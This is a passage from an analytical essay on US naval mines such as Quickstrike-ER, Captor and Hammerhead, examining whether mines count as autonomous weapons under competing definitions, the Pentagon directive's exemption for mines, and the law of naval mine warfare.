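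According to HigherGov, the Navy never had more than $11 million a year to buy mines between 2014 and 2023. The Department of the Navy's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026) lists $100.0 million for fiscal 2025, $507.6 million for 2026 and a request for $251.7 million for 2027. All of the 2026 money came from the one-off spending law of July 2025. These totals also cover Hammerhead, and the exhibit doesn't break them down by weapon. The Navy also requested $135.8 million for extra-large uncrewed submarines in 2027, up from $3.3 million in 2026.

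### Better delivery does not make a mine more selective

The wings and navigation kit have no function once the mine is in the water, so a mine that glides to within five metres of its planned position is no better at distinguishing a frigate from a ferry than one that a crew rolled off a ship. Peak describes the weapon that the Air Force dropped in 2019 as JDAM and wing kits combined with "existing mine components".

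Any improvement in discrimination comes from the Mk 71, which the Navy is buying for the Mod 3 versions of Quickstrike and for the Mk 68. The budget summary lists only wings, tails and bomb bodies as Quickstrike-ER's main hardware, so it is unclear whether that mine will have the Mk 71.

Accurate placement can still change which ships a mine endangers. Suppose a naval base and a ferry terminal have separate channels 500 metres apart. An unguided mine meant for the naval channel might land in the other one. If accurate placement raises the share of warships among passing vessels from 5 to 50 per cent, the earlier table shows that warships cause 95 per cent of actuations instead of 49 per cent, with the same fuze. This gain depends entirely on people choosing the naval channel.

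### Records, clearance and secrecy

Exact placement makes it easier to remove mines later. If a navy knows the position of each of 12 mines to within 100 metres, its minehunters have to search less than 0.4 square kilometres. Without records, they have to search the whole lane, which is 20 nautical miles long and covers 137 square kilometres. Good records would have shortened the clearance of the Strait of Hormuz.

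A minefield record may hold only the positions that planners chose. There is no published description of Quickstrike-ER or Medusa reporting where its mine ended up. If the wings fail on one mine out of twelve, it may lie kilometres from its recorded position, perhaps in a channel that nobody meant to close. Medusa also cannot receive satellite signals underwater. If its navigation error grows by 0.2 per cent of the distance travelled (an assumed figure), a 50-kilometre run ends 100 metres off. Surfacing for a satellite fix would correct the error but risk detection.

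Laying a mine from a distance also makes it harder to see the traffic around it. A bomber crew 40 miles away may not see a fishing fleet that the crew of a minelaying ship could. An uncrewed submarine travelling at 3 knots takes nearly four days to cover 500 kilometres, so its mine may reach the bottom days after someone gave the order to lay it.

A navy that lays mines covertly cannot warn bystanders to leave while it keeps the mines secret. By contrast, when American aircraft laid 36 mines off Haiphong in May 1972 with a 72-hour arming delay, President Nixon announced the mining so that foreign ships could leave. Swart and Truver count nine ships that left and 27 that stayed.

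Precise delivery probably improves human control in water that a navy would have mined anyway, because people can choose the area more exactly and find the mines afterwards. But the Navy wants Quickstrike-ER and Medusa mainly for defended water, where it would otherwise have to accept heavy risk or lay no mines. Better delivery there leads to more minefields, and accurate records of the mines' positions don't protect a neutral ship that enters a minefield during the war.

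Iran is also working on this problem, with rockets that carry mines. *US Claims Strike on Two Iranian Sea Mine Launchers* (MarineLink, 2026) reports that the launchers American forces struck in August were on Larak Island. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) argue in *Iranian Launchers Struck By U.S. Held Exotic And Highly Concerning Rocket-Delivered Sea* that such rockets threaten the southern route through the strait. Rockets can lay mines there without a boat that American forces could intercept, but they probably place mines much less accurately than Quickstrike-ER does.

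### Whether the United States laid mines against Iran

No public evidence shows that the United States laid mines in the 2026 war. Swart and Truver wrote that there was "no indication" that American planners had seriously considered it. Both have long experience of naval affairs, and they had good reason to look for signs of it because they were arguing that the Navy should mine Iran's ports. Later reporting fits their account. *Mine warfare with Iran hampers US efforts to win control of Hormuz*, published by Mint, describes Iran laying mines while American forces cleared them and attacked the crews laying more. Slayton (2026) dates the start of the clearance to around the end of April in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*.

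The Navy blockaded Iranian ports with ships and aircraft instead of mines. A warship can stop a tanker, inspect it and let a cargo of food through, which a mine cannot do. American mines would also have frightened the captains and insurers Washington was trying to reassure.

A submarine could have laid a few Mk 67s without outsiders knowing, but so few of the mines are left that a sizable secret campaign is very unlikely.

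## When does a mine select its target?

Using wings or uncrewed submarines to deliver a mine changes where it lies but does not change how it responds to passing ships. The dispute over whether mines are autonomous weapons is about how they respond. Most participants agree that an autonomous weapon selects and engages its own targets, but they disagree about what "selects" means.

### Four definitions

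A 2012 US Defense Department directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) reprint both definitions and propose a sharper one, under which a weapon is autonomous if it is intended to select and attack specific targets that no person has decided to attack.

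The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). A person activates the weapon, which then applies force when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature or speed of a type of vehicle.

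The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wanted a definition that would suit a treaty. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) describes a weapon that can independently select and engage targets based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints."

In these definitions, "once activated" sets the moment after which human involvement counts as "further intervention". A crew activates a mine by laying it, so choices made beforehand, such as the target class and the ship count, do not count. "Engage" is the easiest term to interpret, since it means applying force. In most mines, selecting and engaging are a single event, the closing of a firing circuit. In Captor, the torpedo's run separates the two by most of a minute.

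"Select" is harder to apply to mines. The directive defines target selection as the determination that a particular target or group is to be engaged, but it leaves open whether a circuit can determine anything. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) explains the word with a list: search for or detect, identify, track, select. A contact mine doesn't identify or track anything, so it selects a target only if detection alone counts as selection. The 2025 paper explicitly states that mines match its definition and calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

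A "specific" target is one that somebody has found, as opposed to anything that fits a description. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, illustrates this with the sensor fuzed weapon, an American bomb that scatters small heat-seeking munitions over a group of tanks. He calls it semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the group of vehicles, though not which munition hits which tank. If a pilot dropped the same bomb into an area without knowing of any vehicles there, he writes, the bomb would be selecting its own targets.

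The definitions also differ in their verbs. The Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do but a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do, so one weapon could meet both definitions. Scharre and Horowitz use "intended" throughout, so their classification depends on how people plan to use the weapon. Crootof considers only what the weapon is capable of.

### Seven cases

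The table applies the four definitions to five kinds of mine and two other weapons, a homing torpedo that a crew fires at a ship it has seen and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. The Harpy flies over an area searching for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its criteria. The Defense Department column uses only the wording quoted above and ignores the policy's separate exclusion of mines.

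| Is it an autonomous weapon? | Defense Department | Scharre and Horowitz | ICRC | Crootof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Arguable | No, though the wording fits | Yes | No |
| Simple influence mine | Arguable | No, though the wording fits | Yes | Probably not |
| Mine with a signature library | Yes | No, though the wording fits | Yes | Yes |
| Rocket rising mine | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it analyses its data |
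| Captor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homing torpedo fired at a ship someone has seen | No | No | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are inferences, because the sources of the four definitions don't discuss rocket mines or name Captor. Crootof's example is the Russian PMK-2, which works the same way as Captor. Scharre and Horowitz also use it, and add that the United States once had such mines and retired them.

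In the last three rows, all four definitions class Captor and the Harpy as autonomous and the torpedo as not autonomous. They differ on ordinary mines, so the hard question about Captor is why it should count as autonomous when a bottom mine with equally good sensors does not.

The torpedo row needs some explanation because a homing torpedo does some things on its own. The first, the German Zaunkönig, or Wren, of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. But a submarine crew fired it only after finding an enemy ship, and Scharre and Horowitz argue that the hydrophones merely corrected the crew's aim. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons whose only autonomy is in navigation or locking on to a target that people have already defined.

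The Mk 46 torpedo is therefore semi-autonomous when a frigate's crew fires it at a submarine they have detected, but when a Captor capsule releases it, the capsule and torpedo together are autonomous. These classifications are consistent because the definitions apply to a whole weapon system, including its sensors and the way it receives a target.

This is harder to reconcile with Crootof's view that how people use a weapon does not affect its autonomy. She compares weapons to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean one spot a person has picked or find its own way around a room. She argues that a Roomba is still an autonomous robot even if its owner only ever uses it on single spots. By that reasoning, a modern torpedo that can tell one sound from another and would attack a suitable vessel if fired blind might be autonomous even when its crew has a target in view. She avoids this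 result by classifying munitions that pursue a specific, preselected target as semi-autonomous.

### The argument that Captor is a special case

Scharre and Horowitz give the best-known reason for separating Captor from other mines. They concede that no person is involved when an ordinary mine explodes, but they leave ordinary mines out of the debate because these are "extremely simple devices, and therefore predictable", and because people know where they are. Even if aircraft scatter the mines, people know which area is mined, and the mines do not move. The person who lays a mine may not know which ship will set it off but knows where it will explode.

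A mine that releases a torpedo is different, they argue, because in practice it selects and engages targets on its own, whereas the Wren homed in on a target that a person had selected. It also has "greater freedom of maneuver" than a mine that explodes in place. They therefore consider it "arguably, more similar to loitering munitions than to traditional mines". Scharre, who had helped shape the 2012 directive while at the Pentagon, made nearly the same argument in 2014.

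Scharre and Horowitz distinguish loitering munitions from other guided weapons by whether a person must know the specific target for the weapon to be useful. The HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, flies for only about four and a half minutes, so it will probably run out of fuel and miss unless somebody fires it at a radar they know about. The Harpy, a loitering munition that may use a similar seeker, can search for more than two and a half hours, so people can launch it without knowing of any particular radar.

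The next table extends that test to mines. The HARM and Harpy figures are theirs, and the rest come from earlier sections.

| Weapon | Time it can wait or search | Distance | Useful without a known target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk 46 torpedo fired by a crew | 6 to 8 minutes | Runs at least 7.3 km | Hardly |
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | Flies up to 90 km | Hardly |
| Harpy | At least 2.7 hours | Flies up to 500 km | Yes |
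| Captor | Probably months | Detects to about 1 km | Yes |
| Bottom mine | Months | Damages within tens of metres | Yes |

Scharre and Horowitz are right that Captor belongs with the Harpy on this test, but so does the bottom mine. People leave any mine in place because they do not know which ship will come. Scharre and Horowitz partly acknowledge this in a footnote, which allows that mines could count as loitering weapons that attack a location. They therefore have to exclude ordinary mines on other grounds: movement, simplicity and a known location.

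### Does movement matter?

Suppose two mines hang side by side with identical sensors and stored rules. One releases a torpedo. The other has an impossibly large charge that can destroy a submarine 1,000 metres away. The same submarine would set off either mine and sink. Any selection was over before the torpedo was released, so the torpedo's movement cannot be what makes the first mine select.

A weapon can also move without selecting its target, as Quickstrike-ER does when it glides forty miles to a point that people have chosen. Stationary weapons, meanwhile, may be able to select targets. South Korea has reportedly installed fixed sentry guns, the SGR-A1, near its border with the North. Crootof classes the gun as an autonomous weapon that soldiers use in a semi-autonomous mode, and she says that such weapons may be stationary. Scharre and Horowitz also accept that an autonomous weapon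 can be stationary. They discuss a "static autonomous weapon" on a country's border, which they say would carry a different level of risk from a mobile one. A mine can therefore be an autonomous weapon even if it is fixed in place.

The strongest reply is that Captor's torpedo searches again with its own sonar after release, and may follow a different vessel from the one the mine's sensors classified. This second search distinguishes Captor from a bottom mine, and also from a mine that fires an unguided rocket, which moves but cannot change targets on the way.

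However, a frigate's torpedo makes the same second search, and all four definitions still class it as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target before the torpedo started looking. In Captor, as in every influence mine, electronics pick the target while no person is watching. Captor's waiting capsule resembles a Harpy more than its torpedo does.

### Does complexity matter?

Predicting how a mine will respond is different from predicting which ship it will hit, and the second matters for target selection. A contact mine's response is easy to predict because it explodes when a hull breaks its horn, but it is much harder to predict which hull that will be. The claim that mines are simple "and therefore predictable" confuses the two. A more complex mine can make it easier to predict which ships will be hit. If its software reliably rejects surface ships, the people who lay it can at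 least expect that it will not sink a ferry.

Many ordinary mines are complex. The Mk 71 device in newer Quickstrikes has a separate algorithm for each kind of target, and it probably sorts vessels more finely than Captor's 1979 electronics could. If ordinary mines were excluded because they are simple, there would be less reason to exclude a modern Quickstrike than an old needle mine.

The argument from simplicity is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the same paper. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people mean by autonomy, which they say are independent: how a machine relates to its human controller, how complex it is, and what task it performs. They point out that a mine and a toaster both use simple switches and work with no person involved, but the mine is far more dangerous because of its task. On that account, a mine's simplicity does not determine whether it selects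 targets.

Crootof uses complexity more carefully, to distinguish reacting to a trigger from processing information. A landmine that explodes when somebody pulls a tripwire is merely "automated". One that uses an algorithm to work out whether a child or a tank has set it off, and explodes or not depending on the result, is autonomous. This captures part of the ordinary meaning of "select", because a device that can't reject a target isn't really choosing.

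That line is hard to draw for influence mines. A mine might fire only if it detects a strong enough magnetic change and then a second change within a set period. Engineers can build that rule from relays and a clock or write it in software, and the mine will attack the same ships either way, so it seems odd to call only the software version autonomous. Even a contact mine can produce selective results. A frigate will pass over a mine moored 12 metres down, but a laden supertanker will hit it. A program that rejected smaller ships might produce the same result, but here people did the sorting when they chose the depth.

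Crootof concedes that critics could call her line between automated and autonomous weapons arbitrary "with some justification", but she thinks even a minimal level of independent analysis is a relevant difference. At a 2016 ICRC expert meeting, all three speakers on the subject agreed that no clear line separates the two.

### Does a known location matter?

Captor's location is about as well known as that of any mine an aircraft drops. Its capsule hangs from an anchor, and its torpedo's range limits where an attack can happen, so planners can draw the area as a circle on a chart. The circle is much larger than a bottom mine's, which gives planners less control. But the difference in size can't by itself explain why Captor selects its target and a bottom mine does not.

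The better version of the argument is that choosing a place can stand in for choosing a target. If only one ship will ever pass over a spot, whoever mines the spot has in effect picked the ship. How far this holds depends on traffic as well as area. If $\lambda$ vessels a day cross a passage of width $L$ at random, and a mine reaches a distance $r$ to either side, the average number that come within reach over $T$ days is

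$$n=\frac{2r}{L}\,\lambda T .$$

Suppose a bottom mine reaches 30 metres in a shipping lane 3,700 metres wide, and a Captor reaches 1,000 metres in a passage 100 kilometres wide. If 20 vessels a day use each route, then over 30 days about 10 vessels come within reach of the bottom mine and 12 within reach of the Captor. The people who laid the bottom mine know far more exactly where the explosion will be than those who laid the Captor, but no more about which ship it will hit. They may know less, because Captor rejects surface ships.

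The newest ICRC paper (2026) states that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, "or exactly when or where". But someone who lays a bottom mine does know where, to within the accuracy of the drop. The ICRC's earlier position was looser: the user does not choose or even know the specific target, and "the precise timing and/or location" of the force. With "and/or", the description can include mines, whose users usually know the place but not the ship or the time.

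A navy can also lose track of where its mines are. Scharre and Horowitz note that people control a mine only if they keep accurate records and hold the territory around it. Navies rarely hold the water they mine the way an army holds a field. If Iran lost track of some of its mines in the Strait of Hormuz, as American officials claimed, it did not meet this condition for those mines, even though they were simple and most may never have moved.

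The special-case argument therefore works better as an argument about risk than about selection. Captor's longer reach and its torpedo's ability to search again are good reasons for extra care. But anyone who says that Captor selects its target and a bottom mine does not must accept that two weapons with the same sensors and rules can differ in who picks the target just because one warhead travels through the water. They must also decide how to classify rocket mines. The EM-52's unguided rocket leaves the mine but cannot search, while the PMR-2's rocket homes, though only for a few seconds.

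The special case may appeal partly because Scharre and Horowitz start from the view that autonomous weapons, however defined, "generally do not exist today", and that a definition covering many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. A few torpedo mines and the Harpy fit that view as rare exceptions, whereas the world's stocks of ordinary mines would not. This is a reasonable way to build a definition for discussing new weapons, but it is not evidence that old mines do not select their targets.

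### The view that every mine selects

Anyone who rejects the special case can extend the label to all mines. The ICRC does so, and the Defense Department's wording allows it. The argument is that nobody decided to attack this particular ship, something in the mine determined that it would be attacked, and no person could intervene. Crootof discusses a still broader definition by the philosopher Peter Asaro, which covers any automated system that can start lethal force without a "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" by a person.

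This view treats like cases alike and avoids hard questions about how much computing counts as a conclusion. But Crootof objects that such broad definitions make the crudest landmine as autonomous as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The view also implies that navies have used autonomous weapons for well over a century, and that the most common ones can hardly tell one ship from another. "Select" would then no longer imply discrimination, since a contact mine's target profile would be anything that pushes on the horn hard enough, including a drifting log.

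At the 2016 meeting, some participants argued that the ICRC definition was too broad to use for regulation. The ICRC replied that it did not intend the definition as the basis for a ban. It wanted to study existing weapons alongside future ones, because all of them raise the same questions about lawful use and responsibility. That is a fair answer, but it means that classifying a mine as autonomous gives little indication of whether anyone should object to it.

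In 2014 the ICRC defined autonomous weapons as those that can "independently select and attack targets", and Scharre and Horowitz wrote a year later that their own definition essentially mirrored it. But the ICRC now applies its definition to all mines, while Scharre and Horowitz apply theirs only to mines that release a torpedo.

### The view that no mine selects

Others hold that the people who lay a mine do all the target selection when they choose its location and settings. On this view, an order to attack any submarine in a certain passage during a certain month already defines a "specific target group", so even Captor would be semi-autonomous.

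The ICRC thinks that every mine selects its target, but it also insists that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. Scharre and Horowitz likewise avoid the word "decision" for anything that a weapon does. The ICRC's two positions are compatible if selecting and deciding are different acts. A planner decides to attack whatever meets the criteria, and the mine's sensors then sort the passing ships. Human responsibility for the attack therefore does not show that a human picked the ship.

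The main problem with the view is that it is too broad. People also choose the class of target and the area when they launch a Harpy. They would do the same with a far more capable future weapon, since any such weapon will work within limits that people have programmed. As Crootof points out, nobody will simply instruct an autonomous weapon to "eliminate the enemy". If choosing a class and an area counts as selecting the targets, no weapon ever selects its own targets, and the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons disappears. "Specific" would also lose its meaning, because any description, however broad, would name a specific group.

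In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reached a similar result with a different definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's intent about as well as a person can. No mine comes close to meeting that standard. Crootof objects that the definition would also exclude a weapon that learned in the field which targets to attack.

The view is right about some uses of a mine. If a navy is tracking a submarine and lays a Captor in its path, knowing that no other submarine is near, people have picked a specific target, much as the Wren's crew did. Under Scharre and Horowitz's proposed definition, the mine would be semi-autonomous for as long as those facts held. Crootof would still call it autonomous because of what it can do. If the submarine turned back and the mine stayed armed for another six months, the mine would attack the next submarine that met its criteria,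 even though nobody had chosen that submarine.

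## How US policy and international law classify these mines

Captor is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes mines. The Department of Defense issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "including guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". The 2012 text referred to guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets". The fifth item in the current list of exclusions is the single word "Mines", which the glossary does not define.

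Hammerhead fits both the rule and the exception. The Navy calls it a mine and lays it like one, but the Mk 54 torpedo inside it is a guided munition that can find a submarine with its own sonar.

### Three ways to read the exemption

The wording favours the exemption. Lawyers normally let a specific exclusion override a general inclusion, and the directive regulates whole weapon systems, so a torpedo housed in a mine would share the mine's status. The Navy also buys Hammerhead from its mine budget.

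The neighbouring items on the list support the opposite reading. The two items just before mines are unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, neither of which searches for targets by itself. If the drafters excluded mines because they thought them similarly simple, that reason does not apply to a mine with a homing torpedo.

Scharre, who helped shape the 2012 directive, and Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 reissue, argued together in 2015 that a mine which releases a torpedo resembles a loitering munition more than a traditional mine. The 2023 text still exempts "mines" without qualification, although the Navy had signed the Hammerhead contract nearly 16 months earlier. Perhaps the drafters thought the word plainly did not cover such a weapon, or perhaps nobody wanted to reopen the list of exemptions. Horowitz told reporters that the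 reissue was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

If the exemption does not apply, whether Hammerhead is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether an operator has selected a "specific target group" for it. The 2023 glossary gives a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as an example of such a group and excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". An order to attack any submarine, or any Kilo-class submarine, therefore does not select a specific group. At least under American policy, this rules out the argument that planners select a mine's targets when they choose its target class.

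The definition is less clear about how long a group of targets stays specific. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation its scouts found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A Hammerhead laid in the path of a submarine that the Navy is tracking raises the same problem, but the gap between finding the target and attacking it could last months.

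| If the Pentagon treats Hammerhead as | Does the directive apply? | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A mine | No | None under the directive |
| A semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | None, but officials must document why |
| An autonomous weapon | Yes | Twice, before formal development and before fielding |

Even where the first row applies, other Pentagon rules require lawyers to review any new weapon, and the Navy has its own safety and test procedures.

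### What senior reviewers would ask

An autonomous Hammerhead would need the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because a deep-water barrier mine doesn't fall under the directive's main exemptions. These cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

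The first approval comes before formal development, which for most smaller programmes starts after the preliminary design review. Hammerhead must have passed that point already. The second comes before fielding, which the Department of Defense defines as making a weapon available for operational use, however the military bought it. Hammerhead's fast-track procurement would therefore not avoid this second review. The Navy expects to receive mines from its February order in January 2027. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need, and the Navy has described its need for Hammerhead in those terms.

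Some of the tests would be easy to pass. Reviewers must check that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stops or requests further instructions. If the engagement is the torpedo's run, it lasts minutes and covers a few kilometres. If the engagement starts when the mine arms itself, the time limit is the sterilisation setting, so a mine with a short life would pass more easily than one with a long life.

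Other tests would be hard to pass without a communications link. Trained operators must get clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but a mine without a link cannot report its status or receive a command to switch off. Somebody must also monitor the environment for changes that could cause failures. For a mine, the most important would be a change in who uses the passage.

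Before fielding the weapon, the Navy would also have to show that its engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Navy has a poor record of reprogramming mines quickly, since its hovercraft algorithm for the Mk 71 took years. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. If operators could change Hammerhead's targeting criteria remotely, the reviewers would need to decide in advance how far those changes could go.

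The remote control that the Navy planned in 2019 would address several of these points. Under the exemption, the Navy could leave it out to save money or battery power without justifying the choice to the directive's reviewers.

The directive also sets up a working group that advises the military services on request about whether a weapon needs senior approval. The Navy could have asked the group about Hammerhead, but it is unclear whether it did.

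### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on circumstances such as the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

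The standard does not require constant control. Reviewers look for judgment in a weapon's "envisioned planning and employment processes", so decisions planners make before laying a mine can count. A Hammerhead with no link could in principle meet the standard.

Even with identical hardware, people exercise much more judgment over a short-lived minefield in a passage that only enemy submarines use than over one that lies for six months in a passage that several neutral navies use. The reviewers approve a weapon together with its intended missions, environments and targets, so they could approve Hammerhead for the first kind of field and require a new review for the second. That would be a more useful control than a general ruling on whether the mine is autonomous.

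### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security on 5 June 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

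The 2023 directive, which contains the mines exemption, still appeared to be the latest public version in early December, though the Pentagon could have issued a revision without publishing it. A Just Security article described the update as pending in late July. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December on a Pentagon plan to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. The article does not mention the directive, but that is only weak evidence that no update existed.

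The memorandum does not mention mines. It aims to speed up the military's use of AI, so its drafters had little reason to bring another class of weapon under review. One passage could still affect mines, because the White House wants the AI that the military adopts to be controllable, meaning that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". The memorandum adopts a statutory definition of AI that covers machines that make predictions or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. A mine's classification software could meet that definition, and a mine without a communications link would then fail the test of controllability.

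Provisions in the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill does not say what human judgment should consist of. If Congress also adopted the directive's exclusions, a Hammerhead that sank the wrong submarine might not count as an incident.

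### A mine or a torpedo under the Hague Convention?

International law divides weapons differently. The main treaty is Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which governments adopted after Russia and Japan had used contact mines with few restrictions in their war of 1904 and 1905. Its first article covers three weapons:

- Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour of the moment when the side that laid them loses control of them.
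- Anchored contact mines must become harmless if they break loose.
- Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

Captor and Hammerhead do not fire on contact, so the treaty's wording covers their torpedoes but not the capsules that hold them. This gap matters less than it seems to because states and courts have since applied the treaty's basic restrictions to all naval mines, as *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) explains. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by giving no warning of the mines it laid in Nicaraguan harbours.

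Nasu and Letts, two law professors, cite Captor as a sign that the technical difference between mines and torpedoes has lost much of its legal significance. In 1907 a torpedo ran for a few minutes and could then be harmless, while a moored mine stayed dangerous indefinitely. Captor lay in wait like a moored mine, then released a torpedo. Nasu and Letts add that the modern law of mines depends more on how a navy uses a weapon than on what the weapon is.

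The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that international experts completed in 1994, fits that approach. Its definition, which Nasu and Letts quote, covers any explosive device placed in the sea, or on or under the seabed, to damage or sink ships or keep them out of an area. A torpedo meets this definition while it is in a moored capsule. The most sensible reading is therefore that the law of mines governs the capsule and the law of torpedoes applies once the torpedo is released.

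The table shows how a navy would benefit from calling the waiting capsule a torpedo. The duties come from the manual, which is not binding, but many military lawyers use it.

| Duty | Capsule as a mine | Capsule as a torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| Become harmless | When it breaks loose or the navy loses control of it | When the torpedo ends its run |
| Warn shipping | Yes, with one exception | No specific duty |
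| Record its position | Yes | No |
| Remove it after the war | Yes, as far as possible | No |

If the law classed the weapon as a torpedo, a loaded capsule could lie undeclared for months because the torpedo's run would not have begun. That would defeat the rules' purpose of protecting peaceful shipping, and a court seems unlikely to accept that interpretation.

Under the manual, a navy need not warn of mines that can detonate only against military objectives. Mines that attack only submarines, such as Hammerhead, come closer to meeting this exception than any other type, because almost all large submarines are warships. But a neutral country's submarine is not a military objective, and the mine cannot recognise one. The Navy could therefore rely on the exception only where it had good reason to think no neutral submarines would pass.

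"Control" is the least certain word in these rules. In practice it must mean something weaker than the power to switch a mine off, such as knowing where the mines are and watching the area. Under the stricter meaning, Captor and nearly every other mine that navies have used since 1907 would have been out of control as soon as it was laid. Under the weaker one, Iran lost control of any mines in the Strait of Hormuz that it could no longer find.

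The treaty's rule on torpedoes is also unclear when applied to homing torpedoes. It requires a torpedo to become harmless when it misses, which navies have applied to mean that it must sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of its run. The straight-running torpedoes of 1907 reached the end of their run soon after missing. A homing torpedo that misses may turn and search again, and Nasu and Letts point out that it is unclear when a self-guided weapon has missed its target. If navies are right, a Mk 54 is allowed to keep searching until its fuel runs out, and could hit a different vessel before then.

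The general rules on targeting apply whichever of these labels a mine carries. Nasu and Letts give the example of an autonomous system that watches a shipping lane used by both civilian ships and enemy warships. Using it there would be unlawful if it could not direct its attacks only at military objectives. Whether a mine is lawful therefore depends partly on the traffic around it and its error rate. A Captor that reliably rejected surface ships could be lawful in waters where a simple influence mine would not be.

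### The vehicle that lays the mine

The Navy plans to lay Hammerhead from an uncrewed submarine, which raises a question that Captor did not. It is unsettled whether such a vessel counts as a warship under the law of the sea, which defines a warship as a ship under the command of a commissioned officer, with a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed submarine has no crew aboard, but Nasu and Letts note that the drafters of the original 1907 definition had no such vessels in mind and cannot have meant to exclude them.

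Whether an uncrewed submarine such as Orca is a warship matters in war because only warships may carry out attacks at sea. If it is not a warship, the Navy could use it lawfully only from a warship that kept sufficient control over it. That rule would be difficult to apply to a vehicle that leaves a pier and travels alone for days to lay mines.

In peacetime, a ship has a right of innocent passage through another country's coastal waters, but a weapon has no right to be there. A coastal state that found an uncrewed minelayer could treat it as a weapon and seize or destroy it. In a milder incident in December 2016, a Chinese warship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while an American survey ship was recovering it.

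### Mines and the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A group of experts has been negotiating a draft text. Its mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", so states with large mine stocks can easily argue that older mines fall outside it. The Soviet Union had a torpedo mine in 1972 and the United States deployed Captor in 1979, and neither mine looks like an emerging technology. Hammerhead would be harder to exclude on this ground if it uses machine learning to classify submarines.

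The convention has also excluded sea mines before. Its protocol on mines and booby traps covers weapons on land, including beaches and river crossings, but not anti-ship mines at sea.

In September 2026 the draft lost several of its strictest provisions. *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post report, says the two countries secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify any target an AI system identifies before a strike. The draft also lost requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethics. The summary does not mention mines.

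The verification rule would have affected mines more than most weapons. An operator can look at a drone's video before approving an attack, but cannot see a moored mine's sensor data unless the mine can transmit it. If the rule had survived and covered mines, a programmable influence mine without a communications link could not have complied, and Hammerhead could have complied only by waiting for permission to fire. The rule would probably not have applied to needle mines, even though they are less selective, because a swinging needle is not an AI system in any ordinary sense.

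Dropping the word "predictably" matters less for mines. It is much easier to predict how a mine will respond to a signature than which ship will produce that signature, so a government could have claimed compliance based on the response alone.

The convention's members were due to consider the results at a review conference in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any one of them, including the United States, Russia or China, could block a rule that covered its mines.

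## What these mines show about regulating autonomous weapons

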